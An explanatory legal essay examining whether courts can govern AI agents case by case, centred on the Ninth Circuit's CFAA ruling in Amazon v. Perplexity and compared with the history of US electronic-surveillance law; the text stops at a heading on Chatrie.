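# Can case-by-case adjudication govern rapidly advancing AI agents?

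## The question, the legal terms and the argument to be tested

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little step-by-step direction. American courts have begun to decide disputes about AI agents under statutes that predate these agents. The courts are making law through case-by-case adjudication, in which each decision settles one dispute on its own facts. It is unclear whether this method can govern AI agents, because companies release new ones every few months and a court can rule only on the agent in the case before it.

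The first of these cases to reach a federal appeals court shows the difficulty. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over Comet, a web browser whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon.com for its user. On August 4, 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity for the time being. As Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the decision depended on where the software runs, and Comet's assistant works through the browser on the user's own computer. By the time of the ruling, Perplexity had also been selling Computer, an agent that works in the cloud on remote machines, for more than five months. Goldman (2026) reported its launch in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* and describes it as a tool for research, writing and coding. Computer may never shop on Amazon, but a company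 that wants to sell a cloud-based shopping agent cannot learn from the August ruling whether the same law would treat its agent the same way.

Three weeks after the ruling, Perplexity released an agent that runs on the user's device (Deutscher, 2026, *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent*). By early November, it had added a set of agents for everyday office work (Moon, 2026, *Perplexity's 'teammates' are the company's AI agents for daily work tasks*).

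### What an AI agent does

A chatbot answers a question about kettles. An agent finds a kettle, puts it in the basket and pays for it. By February 2026, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, agents could work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. (NIST is the US government's standards agency.)

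Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, sets four conditions instead of choosing one definition. The system must do most of a task without continuous user input. It must break a broad goal into steps, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without an instruction for each use. It must be able to change something outside the conversation, for instance by writing to a computer. It must also cope with vague instructions and new tasks, unlike older automation, which did one fixed job.

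Comet's assistant is a fair example of how an AI agent works. Suppose a user asks it for a kettle. The assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press, and the assistant carries it out on the page. Only the browser, not Perplexity's servers, exchanges data with Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes this sequence, which mattered a great deal to the judges.

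Unlike Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent can visit websites from a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, according to Staufer and colleagues, so the machines connecting to a shop's website are OpenAI's. ChatGPT Agent also asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, whereas Comet, as of the end of 2025, carried on by itself once the user had given the order. Where the software runs may matter more than anything else to a court deciding who entered the shop's computers, and Wu argues that agents are increasingly moving to their providers' machines.

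### How a dispute becomes a ruling

A court has to wait for someone to sue before it can take up a subject, however important the subject is. A civil case in the federal courts opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states what the defendant did, which law that conduct broke and what the court should do about it. Amazon filed its complaint on November 4, 2025, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Amazon alleged that Comet had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, in breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against computer hacking.

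Years can pass between a complaint and a trial. A plaintiff who says the harm is happening now can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the conduct until the court has heard the whole case. The plaintiff has to show that it will probably win, that without the order it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that fairness between the parties and the public interest favor the order. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, calls this a high burden. The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, thought the question was close but decided on March 9, 2026, that Amazon had met this burden.

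The losing side can then appeal. Most orders in a federal case cannot be appealed until the case is over, but injunctions can be appealed immediately, which is how the Ninth Circuit could rule only nine months after Amazon sued. An appeals court hears no witnesses. Three judges read the trial court's record, hear the lawyers argue and publish an opinion. Here they vacated (cancelled) the injunction and remanded the case (sent it back to the trial court to continue). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left that ruling in place on September 10.

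The panel's decision did not end the lawsuit. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that the panel judged only Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far. The parties may add more evidence, and a final judgment could also be appealed.

### What a ruling binds

A court's holding is what it needed to decide to settle the case, and it is the part of the decision that later courts must follow. Passing remarks and points the court assumed without deciding are not binding. How far a holding binds depends on which court made it. A trial court's ruling binds the parties. An appeals court's published holding binds the trial courts in its region and later panels of the same court, but courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it. A Supreme Court holding on federal law binds every court in the country.

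In an older case, a company called Power Ventures kept using Facebook's computers, with the consent of Facebook's users, after Facebook had told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that the users' consent was not enough once the platform had withdrawn its own. Ten years later, Judge Chesney applied that holding to Comet. The Ninth Circuit neither overruled nor applied the 2016 holding. In its August opinion, quoted by Wu, the court noted that the 2016 court had assumed "without discussion" that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook's computers. Because an assumption is not a holding, the 2026 panel could decide for itself who accesses the computers when an agent shops.

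A narrow ruling is one whose holding is tied to the particular facts and statute before the court. The Ninth Circuit panel deliberately made its ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

### Statutes and agency rules

A legislature writes a statute in general words, and the statute applies to everyone it covers from the day it takes effect, whether or not anyone has had a dispute. The CFAA, which dates from 1986, makes liable whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Those words do not mention agents. At the appeal hearing, one of the judges, John Hinderaker, remarked that the law was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a news report on Stockopedia. A legislature can pick its subject, take evidence from anyone and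 change the law without waiting for a lawsuit. But it needs a majority to act, and a bill in Congress needs one in both chambers and then, usually, the president's signature.

Executive-branch and independent agencies issue rules under powers that a statute gives them. Typically the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final text that binds everyone it covers, much as a statute does. A court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the agency's powers. Much of what agencies publish about AI is not a rule in this sense. The NIST initiative, for example, aims to foster industry-led technical standards, which have no legal force of their own.

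The three kinds of law also depend on each other. Courts interpret statutes and agency rules, and Congress can undo a court's reading of a statute by rewriting the statute. When the Supreme Court interprets the Constitution, Congress can add protections beyond those the ruling requires, but only a later decision or a constitutional amendment can overturn the ruling.

### Three measures

To compare courts with other rule-makers one needs to know what a good performance would look like. Three measures cover most of it.

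- Lag is the time between the first use of a technique and the first binding rule on it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, with its own virtual computer, in July 2025, and the Ninth Circuit left such designs undecided in August 2026, by which time the lag for them had passed a year.
- Reach is how many later designs and uses a rule decides without a new case or a new law. A rule about "agents that run on the user's computer" has less reach than a rule about "software that follows a user's instructions".
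- Correction time is how long a mistaken or outdated rule stays in force before something replaces it. The Supreme Court held in 1928 that tapping a telephone line from outside a building was not a search, and abandoned that view in 1967, so the correction time was 39 years.

In the first definition, a "binding rule" is one that settles how the law treats the technique, and lag ends when a court, a legislature or an agency makes one. The CFAA in a loose sense covered agents from the day the first one went on sale, since it covers anyone who enters a computer without permission, but it did not settle who enters the computer when an agent does the work.

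Greater reach is not always better, because a wrong rule does more damage when it applies widely, and the damage grows with the correction time. A short lag can also be a bad sign if it means that someone set a rule before anyone understood the technology.

### The argument against adjudication

The case against leaving AI agents to the courts has four premises:

1. Agents change faster than courts rule.
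2. Narrow rulings do not decide the next design.
3. Many narrow rulings do not add up to a general rule.
4. Some other rule-maker would do better.

If all four are true, the law on AI agents should come mainly from legislatures or agencies, and courts should mostly apply it.

Some judges and legal scholars sound sympathetic to the first premise. Allison Burroughs, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts, told a conference in 2026 that existing laws and constitutional protections are "not keeping up, never have kept up and never will keep up" with innovation, as LaCasse reports in *US federal judges discuss the intersection of emerging technology*. *AI for Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2021), a guide for the bench, adds a reason specific to AI: many systems keep adjusting as they take in new data, so courts may have to hear litigation over the same application again even after a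 precedent exists. The premise is about relative speed, though, so a court that needed five years to rule would still keep up with a technology that changed every twenty.

The argument's second premise is that a ruling on one agent design does not settle how the law treats later designs. If it did, the slowness of courts would matter less. Wu argues a version of this premise, that the place an agent runs from is not a durable test for an industry that keeps moving its agents around. Cooley notes that the panel allowed for a different result with an agent that had greater autonomy or communicated more directly with a website's servers.

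The third premise is that judges will not build general rules out of particular cases here, or will not do so in time. It is needed because a defender of the courts can accept both earlier points and still reply that judges have always made general rules this way. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises a related worry in comments printed with McCarthy's post. He expects inconsistent outcomes and high defense costs if courts examine exactly what each provider does to help its users.

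The fourth premise is that some other rule-maker would do better than courts, which could be slow and patchy and still be the best available. Burroughs was complaining about existing laws in general, including statutes, and Baker and colleagues think legislatures cannot match the pace of technology any more than appeals courts can. So a complaint about speed does not by itself favor Congress. Those who want a different rule-maker mainly propose technology-neutral drafting (writing laws about conduct or effects without naming a particular technology), sunset clauses (which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it) and agency rulemaking. A person could accept the first three premises and still find that none of these proposals does better on lag, reach and correction time, so each premise is tested separately below.

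### Why surveillance law is the comparison

Most of the evidence for those tests comes from American law on electronic surveillance, because it is the longest record of courts applying old law to fast-changing communications technology. The old law is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, ratified in 1791. Under it, government conduct that intrudes on a protected interest is a search and must be reasonable, which usually means having a warrant. Courts have had to decide what counts as a search in cases involving telephones, thermal cameras, mobile phones and location data stored in the cloud. They have also stretched statutes. Burroughs's example, in LaCasse's report, was that courts have read the law on pen registers to cover data from cell towers. Pen registers are devices that record details of a suspect's outgoing calls but not the conversation. Police surveillance differs from online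 shopping in ways that limit the comparison, but wiretapping reached the Supreme Court in 1928, whereas the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents came in 2026.

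## What makes a ruling narrow: Amazon v. Perplexity

A holding is roughly a rule that a statute leads to a certain result when certain facts are present. The more facts the court includes in that rule, the fewer later cases it decides, and the narrower the ruling is. The holding in *Amazon v. Perplexity* depends on several facts: a user directs the AI agent, the user's own browser does all the communicating with the website, and the company behind the agent only receives screenshots and sends back instructions. On those facts, the company does not "access" the website's computers as the CFAA uses the word.

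If a later case lacks one of those facts, the holding does not settle it either way. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that offer agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. This is sensible advice for reducing risk, but the Ninth Circuit has not held that a company with such connections breaks the law.

A ruling can also be narrow because it covers only one area of law. The panel interpreted the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which it thought led to the same result. It did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as trespass). It also noted in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, a contract with its users.

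The stage of a case also limits a ruling. The panel was reviewing only a preliminary injunction, and new evidence can still change a court's understanding of how Comet works. The panel's reading of the statute is likely to last longer than its account of the facts, because new evidence presumably cannot change what the word "access" means.

A broad ruling applies under few conditions. The panel could have held, for example, that software carrying out a user's instructions always shares the user's right to access a website, wherever the software runs. Wu recommends something close to this. Or the panel could have held that a company always needs the website owner's permission before its agent accesses the site. Either rule would have covered cloud-based agents as well as Comet.

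A court makes no law on a question it declines to decide. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a leading case on the CFAA, the Supreme Court declined to say whether only technical barriers such as passwords can make access unauthorized, or whether written terms can too. The Ninth Circuit panel also left several questions undecided. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, points out that because the panel found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, it did not have to decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization, or whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss that such a claim requires.

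### The dispute so far

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), another law firm's account, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. The Ninth Circuit later placed Perplexity's decision not to use a "user-agent string" at the core of the dispute. This line of text would have identified the AI agent to Amazon and so let Amazon block it. Amazon found another way to recognize and block the Assistant (the court's name for Comet's AI agent), but the block worked only at first.

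On October 31, 2025, four days before suing, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop. The letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), complained that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". Jones Day reports that Perplexity responded to the lawsuit by saying Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

Judge Chesney's injunction of March 9, 2026 would have kept Perplexity's AI agents out of customers' Amazon accounts. It barred Perplexity from using the agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, and it ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way. The judge refused to suspend the order during the appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to do so, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction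 Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before the ban could begin on March 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

*9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reported that one of the judges at the June 11 hearing worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction. The panel vacated the injunction on August 4, and Amazon asked for a rehearing two weeks later. According to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the panel had failed to defer to the trial judge's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place.

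Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation matters because the August holding depends on facts about servers. If the trial court finds that Perplexity's machines do more than the panel believed, the holding may not decide even this case.

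The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's new assistant Muse. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse. In a pop-up, Amazon told people who sent Muse to its store that the agent was violating its Conditions of Use. Constantin observes that Amazon was now relying on contract law rather than hacking law in both disputes, an option the panel's footnote had left open.

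### Why the court found that the user "accessed" Amazon

Lawsuits under the CFAA are usually about whether access was authorized, and the parties rarely dispute who accessed the computer. Here the whole dispute was over who accessed Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court had treated access as entry into a computer system or a part of one, so the panel asked who had entered Amazon's system.

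In the kettle example, Amazon's servers send the product page to the user's browser before the Assistant takes its screenshot. When Perplexity's servers answer with an instruction to click the basket button, the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's in this process.

Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were not passive but directed where the Assistant went, which made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the store. The comparison slightly favors Perplexity, because the Assistant works out what to do next and Safari's autofill does not. But the panel did not need the comparison. It held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves"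 amount to entering Amazon's servers. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the appeal, called this conclusion legally and technically correct.

The holding requires both the user's connection and the user's direction. A direct connection cannot be the whole test, because a hacker who takes over a stranger's laptop to break into a bank never connects to the bank directly, and nobody would say that the stranger broke in. The panel also asked whether Perplexity was using the Assistant as a tool to get into Amazon's computers, and answered that the user got in, with the Assistant's help. Unlike the stranger, the user had asked for the visit. An agent that lacks either the user's connection or the user's direction therefore falls outside the holding.

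The panel concluded that the Assistant itself could not be the one who accessed Amazon under the CFAA. The statute punishes "whoever" does so, which the panel took to mean a person. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", the judges wrote, in a passage that McCarthy reproduces. The definition they cited includes corporations, so this reasoning rules out the Assistant but not Perplexity or the user. This is the least narrow part of the opinion because it depends on a word in the statute and not on Comet's design. It should therefore apply to any AI agent under the CFAA, wherever the agent runs.

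The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. The CFAA uses the same words to define crimes and civil claims, so the rule applies even when one company sues another. The judges feared that Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for conspiring with Perplexity or helping it gain unauthorized access.

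This argument may put users at risk. On the panel's reading, they are the ones who access Amazon, so they are safe only if their access is authorized. The panel did not say whether it is, and Eric Goldman, in his comments on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against them. Wu's reading of *Van Buren* suggests that it could not. A police sergeant in that case had searched a license plate database for money, against department policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to run the search and the policy limited only his purpose. Wu argues that a shopper who uses a forbidden tool is in much the same position.

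### What happened to Power Ventures

Judge Chesney had relied on the Ninth Circuit's 2016 holding in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that Power, a rival social network, needed permission both from Facebook's users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. By the same reasoning, Perplexity needed permission from Amazon as well as from Amazon's users, so the injunction follows.

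The 2026 panel answered that this reasoning concerns authorization and applies only once a plaintiff has shown that the defendant accessed its computers. The 2016 court had only assumed that access. The facts also differed. Ropes & Gray describes Power as having directly caused messages to go out on Facebook's website.

A 2022 ruling by a California trial court was a closer comparison. A company called BrandTotal distributed a browser extension that passively collected data which Meta, Facebook's owner, had already sent to the user's computer. The court found that the extension was not accessing Meta's servers. Comet's Assistant is more active, since it clicks and buys, but in both cases the company's own servers did not contact the platform. According to Ropes & Gray, the panel found this lack of contact decisive.

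*Power Ventures* still binds companies that do access a platform's computers, but it now covers less than Judge Chesney supposed. For ten years it could be read as a broad rule about anyone who enters a website with only the users' consent. How narrow a ruling is depends partly on the judges who read it later. They can also broaden a ruling, and a later court may extend the 2026 panel's reasoning to agents that the panel never considered.

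### Agents unlike Comet

The panel wrote that its holding concerned the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com "on the record before us", and "not the broader landscape surrounding agentic AI". It expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that means Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. We can test how far the holding reaches by imagining Comet with one feature changed at a time.

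The result could change if the agent runs on the provider's own servers, as ChatGPT Agent does. The user still asks for the kettle, but the browser that requests the product page is now on the provider's machine. Perplexity, by contrast, "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers". If a court concludes that the provider has accessed Amazon, then under *Power Ventures* the user's consent is no longer enough once Amazon has objected.

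The outcome would not have to change for a cloud-based agent. Goldman teaches a copyright case about Cablevision, which offered video recording as a remote service. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. A judge could similarly find that a shopper who sends a cloud-based agent to Amazon is the one accessing the site, though a copyright ruling would not require courts to read the CFAA that way.

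Suppose the agent stays on the user's computer but acts on a schedule. The user once told it to reorder coffee whenever the price drops below ten dollars, and months later it does so while the user is asleep. The connection to Amazon still comes from the user's browser, but the user's direction is weaker. The panel described an Assistant that "cannot operate wholly independently" and that relies on direction from the user, a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*. Because the user still gave the instruction, this case probably stays close to the holding. It would be further from the holding if the agent decided for itself that the household was running out of coffee, and further still if the provider's servers woke the agent and chose the product, because the panel left open the question of the provider's control. The statute also requires that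 someone "intentionally" access the computer. Perplexity had argued that any intent belonged to the user, who directed every action, but that argument is harder to make about a purchase the user has forgotten arranging.

The hardest variant is an agent that hires other agents. Suppose a user asks an assistant to furnish a flat, and the assistant passes the search for a lamp to an agent run by a second company, which the user has never heard of. Unlike in Amazon v. Perplexity, the user did not direct the agent that visits Amazon, and if that agent works in the cloud, it does not use the user's browser either. The point about tools and persons still applies, but it makes the case harder. Neither agent can be the one who accesses Amazon, so it must be the user, the first company or the second company, and the opinion gives no method for choosing among them. Wu would ask whose errand the agent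 was running, and the answer might be the user, although Wu developed that test for one user and one provider.

The relevant facts about even a single agent can be hard for an outsider to establish. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says whatever users share goes into secure storage, where Muse can use it without seeing it. Even if Meta is right about the passwords, a court applying the August ruling would also have to know whose machines connect to Amazon.

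### Was the panel right to rule narrowly?

The judges had good reason to be careful. They called agentic AI an emerging technology, found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what an agent does, and acknowledged that older CFAA cases were imperfect guides.

If the ruling was wrong, its narrowness limits the harm. If sending instructions to a browser ought to count as access, Amazon has lost one kind of claim against agents that work through the user's browser. It can still sue for breach of contract, block agents by technical means and close the accounts of customers who use them, though Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed the account of anyone who used the Assistant. A ruling that no AI company ever accesses the websites its agents visit would have been a far more harmful mistake, because it would also have protected a company whose agents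 entered customers' accounts for the company's own purposes.

The ruling gave a new technology room to grow, which is the other common argument for narrowness, but that room came mainly from the result. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost reports. A broad ruling in Perplexity's favor would have given a company building a cloud-based shopping agent more room. The narrowness of the ruling lets later judges treat a more capable agent differently without overruling anything. In its petition for rehearing, Amazon warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems. If Amazon is right, courts will find a narrow ruling easier to work around than a broad one.

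Goldman complains that the panel did not say how much a provider can do to help its users before it becomes "the legally relevant actor". He compares a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats for popular concerts. As Goldman understands the facts, which are unclear, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won, but Goldman wonders whether, under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, it could properly have sued only the brokers. RMG did more than Perplexity does but less than the provider of a cloud-based agent, and the August opinion would give little help to a trial judge faced with a company like that today.

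Even providers that eventually win have to spend money because of this uncertainty. A provider has to prove which machine sent which message and who decided to send it, and the other side will have its own experts. Amazon's engineers forensically analyzed network traffic and browser data just to create a digital fingerprint for Comet.

A broader rule would not necessarily be easier to apply, though. Under Wu's rule, a court would ask whether the provider had used the customer's session for its own purposes, and Wu accepts that a platform may need discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial) to find out. The rules that are easy to apply are blunt: the website's owner always decides, or the user always does. Judge Chesney read *Power Ventures* as setting a blunt rule of this kind. Wu argues that, under that reading, any platform could expose an AI company to liability under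 a federal hacking law simply by objecting to its agent.

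## Electronic surveillance in the courts, 1928 to 2026

The judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* asked who enters a company's computers when software connects to them. In 1928 the Supreme Court faced an older form of this question, whether police officers enter a house when they attach a wire to its telephone line in the street. The Court decided that they do not, and kept to that answer for 39 years.

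### Olmstead and the trespass rule

Roy Olmstead ran a bootlegging business in Seattle during Prohibition. For several months federal agents listened to the gang's calls through taps in the basement of an office building and on lines in the streets near members' homes. The taps were a crime under Washington State law, but the agents placed them without entering the defendants' property. In *Olmstead v. United States* the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the agents had not conducted a search, because they had not entered a house or office or taken any physical thing. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute.

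The rule settled the status of every listening device that worked from outside, including devices not yet invented. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, wanted the Fourth Amendment to cover every unjustified intrusion on privacy, "whatever the means employed". Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), called his dissent "famed and vindicated".

Six years after *Olmstead*, Congress passed the Communications Act of 1934. Section 605 made it unlawful to intercept a telephone or radio message and divulge it without the sender's permission. In 1937 the Court applied the section to federal agents, so federal prosecutors could no longer use what agents had heard on a tapped line. This undid much of *Olmstead* in practice, but left large gaps. The Justice Department read the law as banning only interception followed by disclosure, and went on tapping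 telephones for its own information. State prosecutors could still use wiretap evidence in many state courts. The statute did not cover hidden microphones, since someone who listens through a wall does not intercept a message on a wire.

The trespass rule still governed cases about microphones. In 1942 the Court found no search where federal agents had held a listening device against an office wall, but in 1961 it found one where police had pushed a spike microphone a few inches into a wall until it touched a heating duct. The people overheard lost the same privacy in both cases. A rule for AI agents that depends on whose machine connects to a website could become outdated in the same way.

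### Berger, Katz and Title III

The Court dismantled this body of law in 1967, in two decisions six months apart. The first, *Berger v. New York*, decided in June, struck down a state law that let judges authorize eavesdropping for two months at a time. Investigators had used the law to plant recorders in private offices while looking into bribery at the State Liquor Authority. The Court objected that the law did not require police to specify the crime or the conversations they were after, to stop listening once they had heard what they wanted, or to tell the target afterwards. Anyone drafting a new statute could use these objections as a list of requirements.

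In *Katz v. United States*, decided in December 1967, FBI agents had attached a microphone and recorder to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles where Charles Katz was phoning in bets. They had not entered the booth, so under *Olmstead* they had not conducted a search. The Court held by seven votes to one that the agents had conducted a search, and that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Later courts adopted the test in Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion, under which police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable.

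Congress passed Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 within six months of *Katz*. It allows police to tap a telephone or plant a microphone only with a judge's order. To get one, police must show probable cause to suspect one of a list of serious crimes and explain why ordinary methods have failed or would fail. An order lasts at most 30 days, officers must try not to record irrelevant conversations, and the target normally learns of the surveillance afterwards. Many of these terms address the Court's objections in *Berger*. Congress moved quickly because it had been arguing over wiretapping bills for years, and the Court's decisions mainly ended the argument. Judges set the minimum, and legislators turned it into detailed instructions that a police officer could follow, which neither had managed alone since 1928.

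*Katz* did not decide what rules apply to national security wiretaps, which Congress later put under separate statutes, including Section 702. Title III protected only communications that someone could hear, so it did not cover data passing between computers until Congress amended it in 1986.

The *Katz* test applies to any technology, but nobody can be sure what it requires for a particular technology until a court has considered it. In his separate opinion in *Chatrie*, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he still would not know how to apply the test. The U.S. Supreme Court majority replied that it had applied *Katz* faithfully for some 60 years, but conceded that the law in this area consists of "guideposts" more than fixed rules. In each of the remaining cases, a court tries to decide how those guideposts apply to another device.

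### Smith v. Maryland and the third-party doctrine

In 1976 a woman in Baltimore was getting threatening calls from a man who said he had robbed her. Police suspected Michael Smith and, without a warrant, had the telephone company use a pen register at its offices to record the numbers dialed from his home. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Court held, by five votes to three, that this was not a search. It reasoned that Smith, like every caller, had voluntarily given the numbers to the company and so had taken the risk that the company would tell the police.

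Three years earlier, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court had said much the same about canceled checks and deposit slips held by a bank. The two cases established the third-party doctrine, under which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith*, the Court stressed that a pen register does not reveal what callers say, and it left the contents of calls protected by *Katz*.

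The doctrine then came to cover more information as companies collected more about their customers, though no court had extended it. In 1979, a telephone company knew which numbers a customer had dialed. Thirty years later, it also knew roughly where the customer had been all day, and other companies held the customer's photographs and letters. Taken literally, a rule about dialed numbers now covered most of a person's private life. Congress required a court order for pen registers in 1986, on a much weaker showing than a warrant needs, but the Supreme Court first refused to extend the doctrine in 2018, also after 39 years. The Court has never overruled *Smith* or *Miller*, and police can still get dialed numbers and bank records without a Fourth Amendment warrant.

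### Kyllo and the device that spreads

In January 1992 a federal agent who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under lamps pointed a thermal imager at Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, from a car across the street. The device showed that part of the roof and one wall were unusually hot, which was consistent with such lamps. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) the Court held by five votes to four that the scan was a search.

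Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, wanted a rule that would also deal with more sophisticated devices already in use or in development. The holding therefore extends beyond heat detection to any device "not in general public use" that the government uses to learn details of a home it could once have learned only by going inside. It covers a radar that detects people through walls without requiring another Supreme Court decision.

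The rule's weak point is its condition about public use. In 2001 a thermal imager was specialist equipment. Since 2014 shops have sold thermal cameras that plug into a phone for a few hundred dollars, and a police officer could argue that anyone may now point one at a house. Justice John Paul Stevens anticipated this problem in his dissent and called the condition "somewhat perverse", since the threat to privacy grows as a device becomes easier to get. The Court has never said how common a device must be to count as being in general public use, nor has it held that thermal imaging of a home is no longer a search. The harm so far is uncertainty, and scholars disagree about how well the rule still works.

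The *Olmstead* and *Kyllo* tests have opposite flaws. The *Olmstead* test relied on physical entry, which stopped mattering once police could listen from outside, so judges had to overrule it. The *Kyllo* test relies on whether a technology is in general public use, so its protection can shrink as the technology spreads, even if no judge changes the rule.

Other parts of *Kyllo* have held up well. The U.S. Supreme Court said that whether police have searched a home does not depend on "the quality or quantity of information" they obtain. An officer who opens the door an inch and sees only a rug has still conducted a search. Twenty-five years later, the Court used that passage to reject the government's main argument in *Chatrie*.

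### Jones, Riley and Carpenter

Before satellite tracking, police sometimes hid a beeper, a type of radio transmitter, in a car or its cargo to help them follow the car. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court held that using a beeper to follow a car on public roads was not a search. The defendant had warned that police would one day watch anyone around the clock, and the Court answered that "different constitutional principles" might apply if that became possible. The Court left that question for a later case, as defenders of narrow rulings hope courts will do.

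*United States v. Jones* (2012) involved a more powerful technology. Investigators had attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep used by Antoine Jones and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices found a search, but five of them based the decision on the physical act of attaching the device. Five justices, including one from that majority, said in separate opinions that long-term tracking itself invades a reasonable expectation of privacy. The holding therefore covered trackers that police attach, but left open tracking through a device the suspect already carries, such as the cell phones most American adults had by 2012.

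*Riley v. California* (2014) addressed whether police may search an arrested person's phone without a warrant. For decades they had been allowed to search whatever an arrested person was carrying, such as a cigarette packet or a wallet. Officers in San Diego had looked through David Riley's smartphone, and officers in a companion case in Boston had opened the call log of a flip phone. The Court held unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search either kind of phone, with an exception for emergencies. The justices rejected the government's proposed intermediate rules partly because such lines would keep "defendants and judges guessing for years to come".

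*Riley* is probably the best result in the series for anyone who favors the courts, because one decision covered every kind of mobile phone and every later model. It left open whether police also need a warrant to collect digital records held by third parties, to which the third-party doctrine still applied.

That question came up in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While investigating a string of store robberies, the FBI had obtained records of which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records located him about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining the records was a search. The majority reasoned that Carpenter had not truly "shared" his movements with the phone company, since nobody can take part in modern life without a phone and a phone produces these records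 automatically.

Here the spread of a technology strengthened the case for protection, whereas under *Kyllo* it weakens that case. The two tests can be reconciled because *Kyllo* concerns the police's device and the other concerns the suspect's, but a phone with a camera and sensors can be both.

The majority in *Carpenter* called its decision narrow. It held that obtaining seven days of records was a search but declined to say whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be, and that question stayed open for eight years. It also declined to rule on "tower dumps", in which police get a list of all the phones that connected to a particular tower.

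### Chatrie, from robbery to ruling
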